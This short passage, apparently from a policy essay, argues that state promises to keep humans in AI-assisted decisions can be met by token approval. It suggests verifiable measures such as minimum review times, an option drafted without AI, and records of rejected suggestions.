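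Even a written promise to keep humans involved in decisions might require very little. An officer who approves the first of 300 ranked options after a few seconds is involved and has formally made the decision. A rival government couldn't easily tell that officer from one who had spent an hour looking for flaws. States could promise more specific measures, such as a minimum time for review, at least one option written without AI, and a record of which suggestions people rejected and why. Outsiders would still struggle to verify these promises, but a state could use them to inspect its own staffs.
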